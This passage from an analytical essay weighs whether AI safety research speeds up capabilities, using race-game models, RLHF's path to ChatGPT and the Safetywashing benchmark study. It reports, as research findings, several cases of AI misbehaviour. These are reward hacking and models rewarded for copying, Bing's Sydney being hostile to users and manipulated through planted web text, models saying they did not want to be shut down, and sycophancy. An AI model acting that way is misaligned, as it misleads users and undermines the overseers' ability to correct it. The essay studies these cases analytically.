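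Now suppose both teams know both skills, and one is ahead by Δ. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it will drop nearly all its precautions if that lets it win. To avoid losing, the leader has to keep its score at least as high as the weaker team's skill, which limits its safety level to Δ. It chooses s = Δ, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than 1.

Knowing a rival's skill can raise or lower the risk of disaster. If the teams' skills are 3 and 2.9, the leader takes full precautions as long as it doesn't know how close the other team is. Once it knows, its safety level drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. But if the skills are 1 and 0.1, the risk is 50% when each team knows only its own skill and 10% when both teams know both skills. The next table gives the average risk over all possible pairs of skills, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

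| Maximum skill, μ | Teams know neither skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |

When skills are private, a winner takes risks only if its skill is low, and it can win with low skill only if the other team's skill is also low. The chance that both are low falls as 1/μ². When skills are public, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close, however skilled they both are. The chance of a close race falls more slowly, as 1/μ.

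Less enmity can reverse the result. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if the teams know both skills and 78% if they know only their own.

### When luck also decides the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They model two states with the same kinds of skill, safety level and payoffs, but a state with score k beats a rival with score k′ only with probability

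P = 1/(1 + exp(−m(k − k′))).

The parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, controls how much a lead affects the odds of winning. At m = 0, each side has an even chance of winning regardless of who leads. As m grows, the model approaches the earlier one, in which any lead is enough to win.

The researchers find an equilibrium for each level of information. If states know neither skill, they all choose the same safety level, and the risk is no higher than when each knows only its own. If each state knows only its own skill, more skilled states take more precautions. If states know both skills, the gap between the skills matters. Knowing both can be safer or riskier than knowing only one's own, depending on m. With a maximum skill of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, knowing both is safer when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6.

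We can see why by applying their equations to two states that know they are evenly matched. If one of them cuts its safety level by a small amount, δ, its chance of winning rises by mδ/4, and a win is worth es more to it than a loss. The cut costs it δ/2, because it would have won half the time anyway and now does so with a less safe system. The gain and the cost balance at

s = 2/(me),

and the states take full precautions if this is above 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

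| Decisiveness, m | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Safety level of evenly matched states | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.56 | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize their results by saying that if the path to a technology is even moderately uncertain, developers who know they are close will not race dangerously, because the extra chance of winning isn't worth the risk of an accident. The table supports this for m = 2 but not for m = 4. At m = 6, where public and private knowledge are equally risky on average, evenly matched states still have a 63% chance of disaster. So the finding that openness is safer at moderate values of m doesn't mean that an open race is safe.

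The Cold War provides examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented the race. But the Americans learned from the public launch of Sputnik that they were close behind in space, and they sped up. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because nobody can measure m for a historical race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low early in a technology's development and rises as the remaining steps become clear. If so, revealing progress becomes more dangerous as AI approaches the capability threshold.

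### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

Developers in these two models choose their precautions only once, so they can't make slowing down conditional on a rival doing the same. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed of development at any time, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1, so a firm at full speed eventually overtakes it. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face the hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold.

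A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace themselves, staying exactly at the safety threshold, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they avoid the hazard. With a constant hazard, λ, above the threshold, both firms prefer pacing if

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If a firm's rival will race regardless, the firm gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth by slowing down, and the rival's progress hurts it just as much either way. The firm therefore benefits from holding back only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

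Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 0.4 a year, β is 0.2 and g is 0.5. If the hazard is below 0.1 a year, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium. If it is above 0.2, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria. The firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about just by slowing down, because the result depends on what the other does when it catches up. (If the hazard grows with distance, a weighted average of it takes the place of λ.)

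So far, each firm has been able to see how advanced the other is. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed lag, until it deploys the model. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g) times this lag before its rival finds out and starts racing too, and it keeps the lead and the extra profit after that. A longer lag makes secret racing more tempting. With the same invented numbers and a discount rate of 30% a year, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last.

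| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| below 0.10 | pacing impossible |
| 0.11 | 6 months |
| 0.12 | 13 months |
| 0.16 | 49 months |
| 0.20 or more | any lag |

Secrecy therefore matters most when the firms have only slightly more reason to pace than to race. In this version, only deployed models earn money or cause disasters, which leaves out accidents with models a company uses internally.

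Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators inside each company, for instance from the testing organisation METR, could reveal progress before deployment and so shorten the lag. Their advice seems opposite to that of *Racing to the Precipice* because the two models are about different uses of information. With continuous monitoring, a firm can see that its rival is still holding back, and the rival knows that cheating would be noticed. A single paper about a company's best model only shows where the company stood at one time. It could make a rival speed up without giving any assurance about what the company will do next, so the case for monitoring doesn't necessarily support publishing impressive results.

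### How much of the race comes from the prize

Racing firms in these models are willing to risk a disaster that would ruin them too. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan separates their reasons by adding three competing laboratories to his model of the takeoff period. Each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to spend on capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future value of all three. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

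Gan calculates that a racing laboratory accepts an extra month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least about 0.083. Ordinary impatience for profits accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because the laboratory counts only a third of the hazard its research adds, since the rest falls on its rivals. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

| What drives the laboratories | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
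|---|---|---|
| All three forces | 50% | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest, but each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| A common rule that maximizes their joint value | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months under the common rule. Removing the contest alone achieves 91% of the common rule's reduction in risk. Removing it when the laboratories already count all the hazard they add achieves only 39% of that reduction, because the contest and the uncounted hazard strengthen each other's effects. The average of the two figures is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

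Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would devote half their compute to capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain that share, given his other assumptions. It doesn't show that real laboratories race mostly for the prize. The model also suggests that restraint by one developer does limited good. If one laboratory alone adopts the common-rule share, the others cut their capability share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

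### Sharing a capability method

Publishing a capability method can change the race by changing the skill gap between rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if both teams know that their skills are 3 and 2.4 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40%. If the leader publishes a method it already uses, and this raises the other team's skill by 0.3, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If an outside researcher publishes a method that helps both teams equally, the gap and the risk stay the same. If the weaker team publishes a method that it already uses and the leader lacks, the gap widens and the risk falls.

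Publishing a method might also allow new teams to join the race. At μ = 4 and with the same enmity, the average risk when skills are public rises from 23% with two teams to 45% with five.

Models differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than a wide gap. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of international competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one isn't very capable, the weaker one doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up. Publishing a method that helps it catch up would then be dangerous. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work by Stafford and others, a larger gap increases the risk when rivals are very hostile. A rival that is far behind may gamble out of desperation, and in that case helping it could make it more careful.

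*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes a surprising argument for sharing capability research. If every laboratory published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance all the others, so each would have to consider the full increase in hazard from its own work. In Gan's model, the laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In the two-threshold model, by contrast, publishing a result with no alignment value can only do harm.

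Gan's argument doesn't justify publishing a single capability result while other research stays private, because the contest would continue and rivals would have a better method. He also notes that real releases are delayed, which preserves part of the head start, and that they reach foreign developers, whom the model leaves out.

Instead of publishing a capability method, a leader can trade it for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the weaker competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. A leader can't trade discoveries it has already published.

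### How a safety method can lead to more speed

A safety method with no capability spillover always passes the test a/c > R. But it can still make developers go faster through risk compensation, just as people may drive less carefully once they wear seat belts.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents Robert Trager and four colleagues' formal model of the effect. In the model, companies trade safety against performance. A breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but it also lets a company perform better at the risk it previously accepted, and competition pushes companies to do so. In some cases this cancels the whole safety improvement.

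Safety improvements still help when companies are already so close to the limit of what they can build that more performance would be prohibitively expensive. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that these improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, since such companies are probably already at that limit. Companies that take some precautions can still drop them, so only a large improvement is certain to make those companies safer.

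We can reproduce both results with the formula for two evenly matched states, taking m = 10 and e = 0.9. Each state's safety level is 0.22.

| What the published method does | Precautions each state pays for | Total safety level | Change in each state's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no publication) | 0.22 | 0.22 | none |
| Adds 0.2 to everyone's safety | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.2 |
| Adds 0.4 to everyone's safety | 0 | 0.40 | +0.22 |
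| Halves the cost of precautions | 0.44 | 0.44 | none |

The method that adds 0.2 makes nobody safer, because each state drops the same amount of its own precautions and goes faster. The method that adds 0.4 helps only because the states run out of precautions to drop. Halving the speed that a state gives up for each unit of safety works much better. A state must then give up twice as much safety for each unit of speed it gains, so it has no reason to speed up. A safety researcher would therefore want to know whether a method replaces precautions that developers already take or reduces how much further precautions slow them down.

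A safety improvement can even increase total risk. Modeling Cooperation say this requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins the race, and they consider it highly unlikely in practice.

Gan's model gives an intermediate result. A 25% increase in what safety research achieves would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories did not speed up. But they respond by raising the share of compute spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements he tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

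If competition cancelled a third of a paper's alignment value, its author should count only two thirds of *a*, and the paper would need a ratio above 1.5*R*. If competition cancelled all of that value, as with the method that adds 0.2, even a paper with no spillover would achieve nothing.

The effect of help on safety also depends on who receives it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety if their competitors are almost as safety-conscious. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. The paper suggests sharing safety knowledge with the leader as one remedy.

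In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by contrast, safety progress can make developers slow down, because firms give up less growth by staying below the safety threshold when it rises faster. With the same invented values of α and β and a hazard of 0.08 a year, pacing can't last if g is 0.5. If g is 0.7, pacing and racing are both equilibria. If g is 0.9, unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium.

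A single safety paper raises the threshold once and doesn't change g, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, that one-time increase may matter too. Evenly matched firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety research catches up, while firms far above it keep racing because they would lose too much by waiting. A safety result that raises the threshold close enough to the firms' position could therefore turn a race into a pause. A capability method that moves both firms further above the threshold could have the opposite effect.

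## RLHF as a test case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research and became part of ChatGPT, so it is a good case for trying to estimate *a* and *c* for real research. People who know the history well disagree by a factor of ten or more about how much it shortened the time available to solve alignment.

### How the method works

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores whatever the system does. For many tasks nobody can write one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A simple formula would often lead to reward hacking, and they connect this difficulty with the wider worry about misaligned AI. Their solution is to learn the reward from people's choices. For a language model, this usually takes three steps:

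1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produces several answers to each request, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
3. The developer trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. It estimates the chance that people will prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as

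1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. In the third step, the model maximizes

r − β log(π/π₀),

where π is the probability that it now gives to an answer and π₀ is the probability that it gave before this step. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from where it started, since it might otherwise find strange answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

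The reward model also saves a great deal of labour because it replaces the human judges most of the time. In the 2017 experiments, people compared short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and needed only about an hour to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

### From alignment research to ChatGPT

Christiano explains his motives in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Since 2015 he had thought that the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people to judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble, because people can't always tell what an action will lead to, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical,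 so they had no interest in what would go wrong if it worked. He wanted to build the basic version so that people would start working on improvements such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

An early attempt at RLHF with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to work toward debate as an alignment method, started a larger team at OpenAI. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports the team's first results, with a version of GPT-2. Changing the style of a text took only 5,000 human comparisons. Summarization took 60,000, and the models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The team published code for a smaller version of the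 model and some of the human ratings.

Christiano then took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of his colleagues began to apply it to OpenAI's commercial models, which led to InstructGPT in early 2022, a year after Christiano left the company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, having trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT but with conversations added to the data (OpenAI, 2022).

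### What the InstructGPT comparison measured

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after the three steps of RLHF. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The contractors also compared models on requests from customers whose data the team had kept out of the training set. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

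Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. InstructGPT was far more useful than GPT-3, but the comparison is poor evidence that it could do more. Raters judged how well an answer met the request, and some tens of thousands of sample requests can't have taught the small model everything the large one knew. The tuning at first even lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, though the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the third step. So the result doesn't show a hundredfold gain in effective compute, which would be an enormous spillover, equal to about 20 months of growth at the earlier rate of 15x a year.

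Some features of the design favoured InstructGPT. Most of the test requests came from people already using earlier versions of it. But the result hardly changed on requests written for GPT-3, or with a second group of raters who had produced none of the training data. The raters were mostly English speakers and had to guess what the customers wanted. Two raters agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and usually only one rater judged each comparison.

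The safety results were mixed. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) when its answer was supposed to use only the supplied text. But it was no less biased, usually complied with harmful requests, and was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic.

### A few days or several months

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2020, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since a 0.3% speedup over four years saves about four days. He called them wild guesses, and thought he was probably among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10.

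Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where Christiano published the post, thought this far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He also recalled that in earlier arguments, people had assured him that a lack of RLHF couldn't be holding back commercial use, because if it were, capabilities researchers would already have been working on RLHF.

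Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable because he thought too many other things affect investment for one product to matter so much. Habryka then estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and thought perhaps $50–125 billion of this depended on which products took off, so ChatGPT would need to account for 8–20% of that portion. Christiano was willing to accept a 2–5% increase in the total. A later commenter pointed out that Christiano's original objection had been too strong, because independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical swing of $100 billion, not $1 trillion.

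Another commenter doubted the total, calculating that a large technology company investing $50 billion in a year could hire some 55,000 people and still spend twice their salaries on equipment. These companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each, so the commenter thought $50 billion was more likely for the major companies combined. In that case, $10 billion would be a fifth of their investment, so either ChatGPT's effect was much larger than 2–5% or the $10 billion estimate was too high.

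Christiano and Habryka disagreed more about how much sooner extra investment would bring advanced AI. Christiano estimated that 2–5% more investment would bring it one or two weeks sooner if the increase lasted, and less than a week sooner if it lasted only a year. Counting all effects, he guessed that withholding the ChatGPT release would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought that this money would go more directly towards advanced general AI than most AI investment does, and so count for three to five times as much. That alone would raise one or two weeks to between three and ten. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race, and his final estimate was 8–16 weeks. Soon afterwards, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half because of a report that it was the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

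The next table converts these figures into alignment work, using the publication rule and the earlier invented figure of 500 people in the field.

| Estimate | Time lost | Alignment work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, for his own work in 2017–2020 | about 4 days | 5 person-years |
| Christiano, for the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 10–38 person-years |
| Habryka, for ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 77–153 person-years |
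| Half of Habryka's figure, for RLHF | 4–8 weeks | 38–77 person-years |

The first row is about a research programme and the next two are about a product. OpenAI could have published the research without releasing ChatGPT, and it could have released a chatbot without RLHF. Someone deciding whether to publish should count only the part of ChatGPT's effect that depended on the research being public. That part is smaller than the effect in the third row and may be smaller than the one in the fourth, because OpenAI could use its own method without publishing it.

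Besides the lost weeks, Habryka worried that Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AI laboratories and that regulation would be much harder with both of them racing. One reply was that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals more, and that startling products can also make the public want regulation. Christiano thought it might even be good for the public to wake up to AI earlier. He also thought that losing a week in 2018 had done little harm, because he valued time early on less than time later.

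### What would have happened without RLHF

The dispute depends on what OpenAI could have achieved with other methods. Christiano thought that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it that way. Habryka thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He was wrong about that, because ChatGPT also had dialogue training and a newer underlying model from the GPT-3.5 series, and anyone could use it for free.

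A better comparison is between two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the first by supervised fine-tuning, on answers written by people and on model answers that people had rated highly. It trained the second with a reward model. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two just after the second came out in November 2022:

| Task | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
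|---|---|---|
| Classifying 250 reviews, with four examples in the prompt | 91.6% correct | 87.2% correct |
| The same, with no examples | much lower | over 30% higher than 002 |
| Average length of a "one-sentence" summary | 23 words | 42 words |
| Rhyming poems | mostly failed to rhyme | rhymed |

The difference in the first row is only 11 reviews, which could be chance. The second row is more informative, because it suggests that RLHF mostly removed the need for a carefully written prompt. That matters a lot for selling a product to the general public. Scale had a commercial interest in the result because it supplied OpenAI with the human feedback.

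Users disagreed about how much OpenAI's later models improved on text-davinci-002. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, saw a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much smaller one from 002 to 003. But 002 also had a better underlying model than GPT-3, so not all of its improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Another user found 002 unimpressive in conversation and almost immediately thought ChatGPT was better.

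Comparing 002 with 003 can't isolate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, such as the training data. And 002 had already learned from human ratings, which some researchers would call a form of reinforcement learning. The difference between the models might therefore show the value of one way of using human feedback over another, and be weak evidence about a world in which nobody had thought of learning from ratings.

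The InstructGPT experiments test imitation alone more cleanly. Raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a version of the same underlying model that had only supervised fine-tuning. This is good evidence against imitation alone working "nearly as well", at least for the kind of request InstructGPT handled. It doesn't rule out that more or better human-written answers would have closed the gap, because the InstructGPT team collected rankings for 33,000 requests but demonstrations for only about 13,000.

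It remains unclear why ChatGPT became so popular. Christiano pointed to the chat format, the ease of access, and people not having noticed how good language models had become. One commenter thought ChatGPT was about as good as 003 and had a worse interface. Since OpenAI released the two within days of each other, nobody could tell whether 003 alone would have drawn similar attention, or whether a chatbot based on 002 would have.

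Habryka's best evidence came a few weeks later from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which was openly hostile to some of its users. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts instead of RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the substitute had led to a product that wasn't economically viable.

The guess about Microsoft's method may be wrong, and even if it's right, Microsoft may have done the training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, but 002 didn't, and neither did LaMDA, a Google model also trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users an extra way to make it misbehave, by planting text online.

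But the episode did expose a weakness in the other comparisons. A company can learn little from average scores on ordinary tasks about how its chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to provoke it. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent terrible ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by its worst behaviour. If so, Habryka could be right about RLHF's commercial value even though the measured difference in quality is modest. He was willing to bet that Sydney's failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix them with more supervised training alone.

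To support his claim that RLHF would have happened without him, Christiano pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who he said would have tried it or something equally good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits Schulman with leading the creation of ChatGPT. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if people had convinced him of the commercial effect. Habryka would have found Christiano's claim more persuasive if an unconnected laboratory had built an RLHF team, but the only other team he knew of, at Anthropic, consisted largely of former OpenAI staff.

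### What alignment research gained

The benefit is at least as hard to estimate as the harm. Christiano thought it was difficult to make progress on harder alignment problems before anyone had implemented the basic solution. If nobody had built RLHF, few people would listen to a warning that it will eventually fail. Debate and several other proposals use the same components as RLHF, most importantly a reward learned from expensive human judgments. Alignment researchers who avoided all work that made AI useful would never gain the practical experience to carry out their own plans.

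He conceded one good argument that the early start had achieved less than he hoped. Most of the follow-up work didn't work well with GPT-3 and seemed to do so only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. In the threshold model, this reduces *a*, because the years gained on RLHF are less valuable.

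Critics also argue that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid whatever looks bad to a human judge, so behaviour that looks fine but isn't may survive, and developers may think their systems are safer than they are. Early RLHF models provide mild examples. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy, which would have rewarded the models for copying. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT was too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

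Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF to see the underlying problems, and that they can produce realistic cases of a system misleading its overseers by deliberately using weak judges and having stronger ones check the results. Without RLHF, he thought, developers would first have tried many cruder fixes instead of looking for a deep one. In both examples above, the developers noticed the flaw and published it, which supports him in one respect. The examples are less reassuring about flaws that human judges can't see, which are the ones the critics mainly fear.

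Critics also argue that RLHF makes systems more dangerous than imitation does. Christiano accepted that a model trained to imitate people won't deliberately do what they wouldn't, while one trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. But he thought RLHF was probably no worse when the two systems were equally useful. Some critics cited an Anthropic experiment in which models trained with RLHF gave answers expressing a desire not to be shut down. Other participants pointed out that large models without RLHF had given much the same answers. If the critics are right, RLHF would raise the alignment threshold, A, as well as bringing AI closer, and none of the estimates in weeks include the higher threshold.

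Christiano didn't think all RLHF research was worthwhile. He wanted each project to show that it addressed an important failure, such as a model giving false answers despite having learned the correct ones. He also acknowledged that most of the benefits he claimed wouldn't be real if alignment by human judgment could never work.

### Reinforcement learning after ChatGPT

Human feedback is no longer the only important reward for language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having trained it to reason mainly by rewarding correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program can check. For more general requests, DeepSeek still used reward models based on human preferences. OpenAI had listed the lack of any "source of truth" during reinforcement learning as a limitation of ChatGPT, and checkable problems provide one.

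Later reasoning models complicate both sides' estimates. The early RLHF team had to build a lot of infrastructure for language models, and its work showed that reinforcement learning could improve them. If that made reasoning models arrive sooner, RLHF had a spillover that Christiano and Habryka didn't count in 2023, when they were arguing mostly about investment and ChatGPT. But developers had good reasons to try training on checkable answers even without alignment research, because it needs no human judges.

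It may also have made the alignment research more valuable. Reward hacking can happen with automatic tests too, much as it seems to have with the summarizing models' human raters. Christiano wanted people to start studying that problem while the systems were still weak.

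## Measuring capability spillovers across safety research

RLHF's history is unusually well known, yet informed people still disagreed about its spillover by a factor of ten or more. To measure c for any safety result, researchers would have to compare actual capability progress with the progress that would have happened without that result. They would need to find out whether the method by itself makes a model more capable, whether capability developers adopt it or build on it, and how soon those developers would have found it anyway.

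Researchers can test how a safety method affects a model's capabilities by training the same model with and without it. Adoption is harder to trace, since leading developers publish little about how they train their models. Nobody can observe what developers would have found without the published research. Most of the available measurements therefore concern a method's effect on a model, or whether safety tests measure anything besides capability.

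### Reporting safety and capability together

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that every safety paper report a method's effect on both a safety measure, such as accuracy under attack, and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard image-recognition test) or the score in Atari games. A method that improves the safety measure without changing the capability measure has clearly improved the balance between safety and capabilities. If both improve, the effect on overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent system can avoid more accidents but also do more damage.

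Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Image classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to be better at this, so a researcher could raise the detection score just by training a better classifier. The result would be no safer than what the field would have produced by default. But some methods improve detection well beyond what a model's accuracy would predict, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count only such improvements as differential progress.

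The proposal would take little effort and would expose the most obvious spillovers, but its results depend heavily on the choice of capability measure. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, so a researcher who reported only those tests would have found a negative spillover for RLHF. A researcher who counted instruction following as a capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika do, would have found a large positive one. Neither result would have included the investment that followed ChatGPT.

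### The capability score in *Safetywashing*

Hendrycks and Mazeika also noted that capabilities research can improve safety. Pretraining, for instance, improves both accuracy and several safety measures. *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, examines how common this is. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

The researchers gave 26 chat models twelve capability tests in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination, which explained about 71% of the variation, gives each model's capability score. For each safety test, the researchers then ranked the models by capability score and by safety result, and calculated the correlation between the two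 rankings. The correlation ranges from −100%, when the orders are reversed, to 100%, when they are identical.

The table gives some of the results. The researchers scored every test so that a higher number means a safer model.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long texts, for experiments on oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
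| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

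For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety tests were strongly correlated with capability. Most correlations with training compute were similar, so a developer could improve many "safety" scores just by training a larger model.

How strongly a safety property appears to correlate with capabilities can depend on the formula used to measure it. Calibration, or expressing the right degree of confidence, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when measured by the Brier score, but only 20.1% when measured by calibration error. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, so both have a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because it also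 improves when a model is right more often.

### Why these correlations don't measure spillovers

A high correlation means that more capable models do better on a safety test. The study didn't test for spillovers, which are effects of safety work on capability. The same correlation would appear if capability research improved safety scores, or if the companies that train the largest models also put the most work into safety.

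In the threshold model, a high correlation is mainly a reason to lower *a*. If a method raises a model's TruthfulQA score only as much as a year of ordinary progress would, models will soon reach that score without it. *Safetywashing* draws a similar conclusion and advises researchers to work on problems that will persist as models grow. This assumes that the test captures the problem, but a test that gets easier with scale may leave out the failures that persist.

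A low correlation doesn't show that c is small either. For example, jailbreak resistance improves little or not at all with capability, but a method that prevents jailbreaks could let a company sell a model it would otherwise have held back.

Rank correlations also ignore how much the scores differ. If a set of models scores between 50 and 52 on a safety test, in exact order of capability, the correlation is 100%. A safety method that adds ten points would raise scores far more than capability progress has. The study's diagram includes "slope" as well as correlation. In the discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024), a summary by adamk, Ren and colleagues, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that the paper never defined "slope". One of the researchers replied that it meant the slope of the regression line, and agreed that the spread of scores across models would be a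 more natural way to make the point.

### Later studies of safety benchmarks

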